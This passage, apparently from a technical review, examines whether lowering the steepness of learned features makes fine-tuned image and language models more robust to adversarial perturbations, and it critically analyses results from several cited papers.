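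To see how much robustness each method inherits, Hua and colleagues also fine-tuned the robust networks on clean images alone. On Caltech-256, linear probing kept at least 20% more robust accuracy than any other method, with similar clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it had no clear advantage in robustness and was less accurate on clean images. They suggest that linear probing preserves robust features but cannot adapt them when the new images are too different.

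This led to a predictor that requires no measurement of the features. It is the difference in clean accuracy between an ordinary linear probe and an ordinary fully fine-tuned model, divided by the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Across 51 models and five datasets, it correlated at 0.896 with the same relative difference in robust accuracy between the adversarially trained versions of the two methods. When a probe matches full fine-tuning on clean images, adversarial probing therefore tends to match or beat adversarial full fine-tuning under attack.

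With the Swin network, for example, the adversarial probe had 83% higher robust accuracy than adversarial full fine-tuning on Stanford Dogs (photographs of dog breeds), but 37% lower on CIFAR-10. The 51 models cover only five datasets, so the correlation may mostly reflect differences between those datasets. Unlike the AS score, this predictor needs labels and two trained models, but the developer can compute it without running an attack.

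The head's starting weights also matter. When fine-tuning begins with a random head, the extractor's gradients depend on those random weights and can disturb useful features. Hua and colleagues instead started with the head from an adversarial linear probe before adversarial fine-tuning. With full fine-tuning of the Swin network, this raised average clean accuracy over five datasets from 76.28% to 84.01% and average robust accuracy from 40.04% to 46.25%. Under AutoAttack, with a radius of 4/255 for the three datasets of larger images, the average rose from 48.3% to 57.0%.

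The largest gain was on Stanford Dogs, where robust accuracy under PGD rose from 24.79% to 45.57%. However, the linear probe that supplied the starting head already had 45.45%, and both models had a clean accuracy of 91.55%. Hua and colleagues kept the version with the best validation result, so they may have selected one that fine-tuning had hardly changed. On this dataset, the gain probably came from preserving the robust features rather than improving them.

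Nern and colleagues' AS scores partly fit this explanation. Training the head before the rest of the network gave a lower score than full fine-tuning in five of six cases, and higher robust accuracy in four. But after training the head, they fine-tuned the whole network for only half as many passes through the data, and this shorter training may also have limited how much the features changed.

Inherited robustness also depends on the radius used in pre-training. Hua and colleagues trained their robust network against attacks of size 4/255. On Stanford Dogs, its adversarial linear probe kept 73.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at that radius, more than any other method with a randomly initialized head. At 8/255, it kept only 30.9%, and several other methods did better. A low AS score or steepness measured at 4/255 would not have ruled out this drop.

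### Fine-tuning ordinary networks

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, studied the more common case of a network with standard pre-training that is fine-tuned on clean images. They fine-tuned a ViT in seven ways, producing 231 models, and measured robustness repeatedly during training. They used a mild attack, 15-step PGD with an L∞ radius of 1/255.

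On Caltech-256, several of the methods reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 training steps, but their robust accuracy peaked at about 25% around step 400 and had dropped to about 10% by the end. Part of the early rise in robust accuracy is unavoidable, because a classifier with a new head gets few images right even without an attack. The later fall is more informative, because clean accuracy was still rising or stable. Li and colleagues think the network increasingly relies on non-robust features of the new dataset. If so, some of the fragility of fine-tuned models comes from the target task rather than from pre-training, and measuring the original extractor could not reveal that part.

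Li and colleagues compared the seven methods by plotting clean accuracy against robust accuracy throughout training. They kept each point unless another was higher on both measures, then calculated the area under the resulting curve, with a larger area meaning a better trade-off between the two.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 (birds) | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
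| BitFit (trains only the bias terms) | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter (adds small compressed layers) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear probe | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The table leaves out three other methods, none of which had the largest area on any dataset. BitFit had the largest area on the two CIFAR datasets and Compacter on the other three. Linear probing did worse than full fine-tuning on every dataset, as it did in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, who also started from networks with ordinary pre-training. Freezing the features preserves whatever robustness they have, which helps after adversarial pre-training but has little value after ordinary pre-training.

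Li and colleagues also argue mathematically that training more weights should make a network more fragile. Their classifier adds up d weakly informative features with equal weights, and fine-tuning adds the same weight again to k of them. Each feature has a standard deviation of 1 and an average of η for one class and −η for the other. They calculate that 99% accuracy requires η to be at least 2.33 / √(k + d), so a larger k would let the classifier rely on weaker features.

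This calculation treats the added weights as if they belonged to k new, independent features. If k = d, fine-tuning doubles every weight, which changes no prediction, so the required η must still be 2.33 / √d. The argument therefore does not show that training more weights makes a network more fragile. The measured results do not depend on this argument, but they also follow no simple rule about the number of trained weights, since the methods that train the fewest and the most weights both did poorly.

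### Feature changes in DINOv2 and CLIP

Recent work on transformers often measures feature changes by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two feature vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) attacked the features of a small version of DINOv2, an image transformer trained without labels, without using any particular task to choose the perturbations. The average similarity between original and attacked features fell to 0.09. Classification accuracy fell to zero, and performance also collapsed on segmentation, which means labelling each part of an image. With extra input tokens trained to make the features more stable, similarity under attack was much higher, and so was performance on both tasks. Larger feature changes thus went with less robustness, as they did for linear probes, but this result compares a network with and without a defence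 and does not test the relationship across many fine-tuned models.

*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) fine-tuned a CLIP encoder on 20,000 ImageNet images to make its features less sensitive to JPEG compression. Fine-tuning brought the features of compressed images closer to those of the originals and hardly changed accuracy on uncompressed images. This shows that fine-tuning can reduce feature changes in a large transformer, but compression errors, like random noise, are a much weaker test than an attack.

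*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports a link between feature sensitivity, adversarial robustness and classification performance. It analyzes each class score separately and does not determine how much sensitivity affects the class the network predicts.

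## What happens when training lowers steepness

If steep features make a network easy to fool, training that lowers steepness should make it harder to fool. Testing this prediction gives stronger evidence than comparing existing networks, which usually differ in many ways besides steepness. The test works best when experimenters measure steepness before and after training, change little else, and use attacks strong enough to expose false gains in robustness.

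### A penalty on steepness

Zhang and colleagues built their remedy for inherited fragility, called Discrepancy Mitigating, directly on the steepness formula. They start from an adversarially trained ImageNet network and fine-tune it on the target dataset by minimising

cross-entropy loss on clean images + λ · LL(f, X),

with λ = 500. A search similar to PGD estimates the steepness, and the trainer then adjusts the weights to lower both it and the classification loss.

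The table compares the method with adversarial training in pre-training only, in fine-tuning only, and in both. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent.

| Target dataset | Adversarial pre-training | Adversarial fine-tuning | Both | Adversarial pre-training, then steepness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 86.02 / 75.44 | 40.28 / 31.56 | 71.52 / 64.49 | 86.48 / 77.73 |
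| NICO | 92.31 / 83.93 | 91.55 / 80.89 | 82.61 / 76.68 | 91.71 / 85.50 |
| Flowers | 86.23 / 77.98 | 90.55 / 71.93 | 81.31 / 77.28 | 87.17 / 81.41 |
| Cars | 61.87 / 45.49 | 70.38 / 44.04 | 65.39 / 59.02 | 64.83 / 53.46 |
| Food | 70.48 / 44.50 | 70.35 / 52.77 | 67.54 / 58.48 | 70.04 / 47.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.78 / 66.10 | 80.68 / 74.53 | 90.88 / 86.93 | 95.62 / 88.63 |
| Alphabet | 99.94 / 99.31 | 99.92 / 99.79 | 99.88 / 99.83 | 99.96 / 99.90 |

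The first and last columns give the most useful comparison, because both methods start from an adversarially pre-trained network and only the method in the last column adds the penalty. The penalty raised robust accuracy on all seven datasets, by 22.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.0 on Cars and 0.6 to 3.4 on the others. Clean accuracy rose by 3 points on Cars and changed by less than one point elsewhere, so the penalty improved robustness with little or no loss of clean accuracy.

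Most of the improvement over ordinary transfer comes from adversarial pre-training. On the Pets dataset, ordinary pre-training and fine-tuning gave 15.70% robust accuracy. Adversarial pre-training raised this to 75.44%, and the steepness penalty added only 2.29 points.

Compared with adversarial training in both stages, the penalty gave higher robust accuracy on five datasets, but its accuracy was 5.6 points lower on Cars and 10.6 points lower on Food. Adversarial training in both stages had the better (lower) decline ratio on every dataset except NICO, although the difference on Alphabet was negligible. For this comparison, Zhang and colleagues' own figures therefore contradict their claim that the penalty has a better decline ratio on most datasets. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was 4.3% for adversarial training in both stages and 7.3% for the penalty, so the penalty's higher robust accuracy there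 reflects its higher clean accuracy.

The robust accuracies probably come from the same ten-step PGD attack as before, because the figures for ordinary fine-tuning are identical to the earlier ones. That attack overstated the robustness of the from-scratch Pets model by about 35 points. Zhang and colleagues report no AutoAttack results for models trained with the penalty.

The paper also does not report the steepness of the trained models, so the experiment does not establish that the penalty lowered it. Nor does the paper test the penalty on an ordinarily pre-trained network, the kind that most developers download.

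The large penalty weight makes the missing measurements more important. The letter-trained network had a steepness of 32.9 on Alphabet. With λ = 500, this would give a penalty of 16,450, while guessing uniformly among 26 letters gives a cross-entropy loss of only ln 26 ≈ 3.3. On that scale, the penalty would dominate training and push the features towards a constant, yet the model classified 99.96% of clean letters correctly. Either the training used a different scale, or the network learned very small features and correspondingly large weights in its head.

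### Separating the penalty from adversarial training

Zhang and colleagues say that a defence based on smooth representations inspired their penalty, and they cite the paper that introduced TRADES. Discrepancy Mitigating works much like TRADES but compares features instead of outputs. Both methods train the network on perturbations chosen to do as much damage as possible.

Adversarial training also lowers steepness, even though steepness is not in its loss, as Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found for class scores. Discrepancy Mitigating could therefore work because it trains on damaging perturbations, because it makes features flatter, or both. Methods that try to flatten features without running an attack during training can help separate these explanations.

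### Limiting how far each layer can stretch its input

One such method works on the weights alone. Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, begin with an image's adversarial distance, the Euclidean size of the smallest perturbation that makes a correct prediction wrong. They prove that a perturbation that changes the prediction from class c to class k must have a size of at least

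(score of c − score of k) / ‖W_c − Wₖ‖₂ × 1 / max ‖J(z)‖₂,

where J(z) is the Jacobian of the feature extractor at z, and the maximum runs over all inputs z within a chosen distance of the image. The perturbation must also lie within that distance.

The first factor is the distance in feature space from the image to the boundary between the two classes, as in Theorem 2 of Nern and colleagues. The second factor limits how fast an attacker can cover that distance. For the linear map A, the bound is 0.217, the same as in the earlier calculation with Euclidean perturbations.

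Someone who pre-trains a network for others to use cannot control the first factor, because the head does not exist yet. Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan therefore try to reduce the Jacobian norm. Searching for its maximum around every image would be slow, so they simplify the problem in three steps:

1. They consider the Jacobian only at the image itself.
2. They replace its norm with an upper bound, the product of the layers' spectral norms.
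3. They replace the product with a sum of squares, which is easier to train on.

The resulting penalty is

(γ / 2) · Σ σₗ²,

where σₗ is the spectral norm of layer l, γ sets the strength of the penalty, and the sum covers every layer except the head.

This penalty takes little compute, but lowering it does not necessarily make the features flatter. Suppose two ReLU layers have spectral norms of 4 and 1, so their squares sum to 17. Halving the first layer's weights and biases and doubling the second layer's weights leaves the second layer's outputs unchanged. Both norms are now 2 and the sum drops to 8, but steepness stays the same.

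To test the penalty in transfer, Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 120 passes through the data, applying the penalty only in the last 40. They then fine-tuned the network on CIFAR-10 without the penalty. Accuracy stayed at about 96%, but the average adversarial distance was substantially larger than for a network pre-trained without the penalty. On Stanford Dogs, Oxford Flowers and MIT Indoor, adversarial distances were roughly 10% larger and accuracy fell by at most 2%.

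These results are evidence that changes made during pre-training can survive full fine-tuning. But a 10% gain is modest, because an attacker can overcome it on average by making the perturbation 10% larger.

Adding the spectral penalty during fine-tuning usually made the networks less robust, but Discrepancy Mitigating seemed to improve robustness at this stage. This is possibly because it searches for steep directions near the target images, while the spectral penalty restricts all directions, whether or not they matter for those images. This explanation is a guess, because the experiments also differ in their starting networks and attacks.

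Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan estimated adversarial distances with Tangent Attack, which uses only the predicted class. It repeatedly finds a point on the decision boundary and uses the boundary's local direction to look for one closer to the original input. The attack does not use gradients, so masked gradients cannot distort its estimates. The search can still miss a closer adversarial example, so the true distances may be smaller than the estimates.

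They report no Jacobian norms for the image networks, which would show how much flatter the features became, but they tracked the weights of both layers on a toy task with four points and eight hidden units. With the penalty on the feature layer alone, that layer's norm stayed under control while the head's norm grew. The decision boundary still moved further from the points, so the head's growth did not cancel the benefit. Extending the penalty to the head left the feature layer's norm uncontrolled and hardly moved the boundary.

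Another experiment shows that the method also works with a head that wasn't part of the original training. A network with one hidden layer was trained on MNIST with the penalty, then its head was discarded and a new one was fitted to the frozen features. The penalty made the new classifier more robust without lowering its accuracy. But the gain in robustness was small for a ResNet-18 pre-trained on CIFAR-10 without labels, and it came mainly from the images that had been easiest to attack.

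### Penalising the response to noise

Another way to avoid attacks during training is to use random noise. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, add Gaussian noise to each training image x to get a neighbour y, then add the penalty

max(0, ‖f(x) − f(y)‖₂² − L² · ‖x − y‖₂²)

to the classification loss. The penalty is zero if the features move by at most L times the input change. A weight λ controls how strictly training enforces this limit.

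After training the extractor, they froze it and compared three heads:

- a linear head trained together with the extractor
- a linear support vector machine (SVM), which tries to separate the classes by a wide margin
- a prototype classifier, which stores one example image per class and predicts the class whose example has the closest features.

Khan and colleagues trained the extractors on the target datasets, so these are not transfer experiments. Using the same frozen features with every head still helps separate the extractor's effect from the head's.

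After training, they also measured the features' sensitivity as the mean ratio of feature change to input change for the noisy neighbours. The table gives this ratio and clean accuracy at three penalty weights, with L = 0.032. Imagenette is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | λ | Mean ratio | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 0.049 | 98.47% |
| MNIST | 10 | 0.028 | 98.32% |
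| MNIST | 100 | 0.021 | 98.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.200 | 78.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.081 | 75.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.034 | 67.00% |
| Imagenette | 1 | 0.103 | 76.36% |
| Imagenette | 10 | 0.041 | 66.49% |
| Imagenette | 100 | 0.023 | 30.69% |

A larger penalty reduced the response to noise on every dataset. It hardly affected accuracy on MNIST but severely reduced it on Imagenette. Khan and colleagues tested robustness only in networks trained with λ = 10 or without the penalty, so the results do not show whether robustness rises steadily as the ratio falls.

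On MNIST, the penalty improved robustness a great deal. The prototype classifier trained with it kept about 53% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack at an L∞ radius of 0.20, while every model trained without it had almost none. Khan and colleagues also used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The penalty raised the average Euclidean size of this perturbation from 0.91 to 1.79 for the linear head and from 1.57 to 2.93 for the prototype classifier.

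The benefit mostly disappeared on colour photographs. For the prototype classifier on CIFAR-10, the average Carlini–Wagner perturbation was 0.194 with or without the penalty. On Imagenette it rose from 0.387 to 0.414, within one standard deviation. The paper is inconsistent about the two linear heads on CIFAR-10: its results section reports clear gains at small radii, but its discussion concludes that the penalised versions did not outperform the others.

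The weak CIFAR-10 results do not refute the link between steepness and robustness, because the penalty may not have reduced steepness much. Measuring with random noise can underestimate the largest ratio by a factor of about 55, as in the earlier example with 3,072 inputs, so the largest ratio could be about 4.5 even though the measured mean was 0.081. Even on the noisy neighbours, 95% of the CIFAR-10 pairs exceeded the limit L.

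The prototype classifier gained more from the penalty than the SVM did on MNIST, while the SVM was the strongest model under PGD on Imagenette at moderate radii. Khan and colleagues had expected the two to benefit equally, since both aim for wide margins. Even without the penalty, the prototypes were more robust than the linear heads under the single-step FGSM attack on all three datasets. Classifiers that use the same features can therefore differ greatly in robustness.

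### Penalising derivatives in language models

Text raises another problem, because an attacker cannot change a word by 1%. Language models turn each token, a word or part of a word, into a vector called an embedding, which can change by any amount. Jukić and Šnajder, in *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025), penalise how strongly the features in each layer respond to changes in these vectors. Their method, JacHess, uses the penalty

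Σₖ ( λ₁ · ‖J⁽ᵏ⁾‖_F + λ₂ · Σ_d ‖H_d⁽ᵏ⁾‖_F ),

where J⁽ᵏ⁾ is the Jacobian of layer k's features, H_d⁽ᵏ⁾ is the Hessian of feature d in that layer, and F denotes the Frobenius norm. The first term targets slopes, and the second targets curvature. The second sum covers only a random sample of features, because computing a Hessian norm for every feature would take too long.

JacHess avoids building the full Jacobian J by combining its rows with random weights v. The average squared length of the result, vᵀJ, equals the squared Frobenius norm of J. For the matrix A, with rows (3, 1) and (0, 2), the weights (1, 1) give (3, 3), with squared length 18, and the weights (1, −1) give (3, −1), with squared length 10. The average is 14, the squared Frobenius norm found earlier. JacHess draws v from a normal distribution, which gives the same average over many draws.

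The penalty needs no labels, so training can alternate between fine-tuning on labelled text and reducing the steepness of the features on unlabelled text. Jukić and Šnajder tested JacHess on models including the OPT family and Llama 2. It raised average scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, by 2 to 4.5 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning and other derivative penalties.

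These gains show that flattening features can improve accuracy on clean inputs, but they do not measure resistance to attacks. Jukić and Šnajder also examine how the models handle perturbed embeddings and corrupted tokens. Stability under small embedding changes offers limited protection against someone who edits text, because replacing a word can change its embedding by a large amount.

JacHess is also a poor test of steepness alone, because it penalises curvature too. Its most effective version put the most weight on the layers that were smoothest before fine-tuning. If the steepest layers were the main problem, one might expect putting the most weight on them to work best.

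### Keeping perturbed features close to the originals

*Robust CLIP*, a 2024 paper by Schlarmann and colleagues, fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on adversarially perturbed images without using labels. The training keeps the features of each perturbed image close to those the original encoder gave the clean image. Shafahi and colleagues' penalty also kept a fine-tuned extractor close to the original, but it compared the two only on clean images.

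This objective limits how far an attacker can move the features. Suppose that for every perturbation within the radius, the new encoder's features lie within a distance r of the original encoder's features for the clean image. The new encoder's features for the clean image are then also within r of that point, because zero perturbation is within the radius. By the triangle inequality, an attacker can move the new features by at most 2r. If the condition holds for every image in a dataset, the AS score on that dataset is at most 2r.

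A network can reduce a penalty on raw steepness by making all its features small, but under this objective that would move them away from the original features and increase the loss. Staying close to the originals should also let existing systems that use CLIP's features keep their later layers unchanged.

### Protecting a frozen network with an auto-encoder

Another way to protect a large network is to clean the image before the network receives it. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* proposes an auto-encoder, a smaller network that compresses an image into a feature vector and then reconstructs the image from it. Its training minimises

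reconstruction error + λ · adversarial contrastive loss.

The second term, which also appears in the paper's bound on the adversarial loss, encourages the auto-encoder's features to stay stable under attack. Training the auto-encoder does not require labels or the large network. The developer then passes the reconstructed images through the frozen network and trains a new linear head.

The paper's theorem covers a classifier that takes the auto-encoder's features directly as input. In the actual system, the decoder and the frozen network sit between those features and the head. The Lipschitz constant in the theorem must therefore account for both, and if either is steep, the bound may be too loose to be useful.

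The paper also constructs an example to show why accurate reconstruction alone is not enough. The reconstruction of the attacked image is almost perfect, but the remaining error still causes the classifier to fail.

A test on two CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes and cars, varied λ while training the linear head on clean images. PGD attacked the whole system, including the auto-encoder, for 20 steps at an L∞ radius of 8/255.

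| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No auto-encoder | 99.54% | 19.14% |
| Reconstruction only | 99.31% | 22.09% |
| λ = 0.1 | 99.00% | 34.65% |
| λ = 1 | 96.81% | 77.42% |
| λ = 10 | 96.66% | 80.28% |

Robust accuracy rose with each increase in λ, as expected if more stable features made the system more robust. This is the clearest such trend among these experiments, but it relates robustness to λ rather than to a measured change in the features. The auto-encoder's training also uses attacks, so it has the same ambiguity as Discrepancy Mitigating. Fine-tuning the whole large network with adversarial training gave 95.39% but required much more computation.

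### When AutoAttack and PGD disagree

Some of the AutoAttack results in the auto-encoder experiments do not make sense. On all ten classes of CIFAR-10, the method's robust accuracy was 40.31% under 20-step PGD but 66.05% under AutoAttack, which should normally be the stronger attack. An adversarial example found by PGD remains valid even if AutoAttack misses it, so the true robust accuracy cannot be 66.05%.

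The order is also reversed for the unprotected CIFAR-10 model, with 1.19% under PGD and 5.08% under AutoAttack. The evaluation may therefore contain an error, and the auto-encoder may not be the only cause.

On CIFAR-100, the method's robust accuracy fell from 56.59% under PGD to 18.25% under AutoAttack. This was slightly below the 18.48% of an auto-encoder trained only to reconstruct images, so the apparent benefit of more stable features disappeared. On CIFAR-10, even the lower of the two figures is far above the unprotected model's, but a repeat with a working AutoAttack could reduce it.

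Masked gradients can produce a false gain in robustness, but so can a mistake in the attack's objective. In preliminary experiments, Khan and colleagues accidentally included their noise penalty in the loss that the attack was designed to increase, which made their models look much more robust than they were. The attack's loss should reflect only how the finished classifier makes its predictions.

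Certificates would avoid this dependence on attacks, but they require a proven limit on how much the features can change. Khan and colleagues describe their robustness as empirical because sampling noise does not establish such a limit. Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan prove a general lower bound on the adversarial distance, but they evaluate their trained networks with Tangent Attack.

### When margins shrink too

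A measured drop in steepness does not guarantee a more robust classifier, because the same training can narrow its margins. Khan and colleagues point out that a stricter limit L brings the features of different classes closer together. The guaranteed radius is a margin divided by L, so it may not grow when both shrink.

The map A shows how much the result depends on which weights change. The table still uses the identity head and the image with both pixels at 0.5. The third column gives the most the margin can fall per unit of L∞ input change. Dividing the margin by this value gives the true radius.

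| Change to A | Steepness | Fastest fall in margin | Margin | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Halve all the weights | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| First feature becomes 2x₁ + x₂ | 5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| Second feature becomes x₂ | 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Halving all the weights halves steepness but does not affect robustness. The last two changes both lower steepness from 6 to 5, but they have opposite effects on the radius. Changing the first feature reduces the radius by a third because it removes part of the evidence for the correct class. Changing the second doubles the radius because it weakens the competing class.

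A penalty on steepness does not favour either of the last two changes over the other. Discrepancy Mitigating trains on labelled images while it penalises steepness, so the classification loss can push the network towards the change that preserves the margin. A method that flattens features before the task is known has no classification loss to do this. This may be one reason the spectral penalty produced smaller gains, though the experiments are too different to test this.

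In these experiments, training features to withstand chosen perturbations often makes a classifier more robust, and restricting the weights during pre-training can help a little. None of the experiments on image networks reports worst-case steepness, margins and reliable robust accuracy together, so they do not establish that lower steepness makes networks robust, or how much of the gain comes from flatter features.

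Discrepancy Mitigating could provide a better test without major changes. Researchers could fine-tune several copies of the same adversarially pre-trained network with different values of λ, then measure each copy's margins, accuracy under AutoAttack, and steepness corrected for feature scale. They could train a second set on perturbations found by the same search, using an ordinary classification loss instead of the penalty. If the two sets were equally robust at the same steepness and margin, that would support the causal explanation. If the second set were just as robust but its features stayed steeper, training on perturbed images would be the more likely cause.
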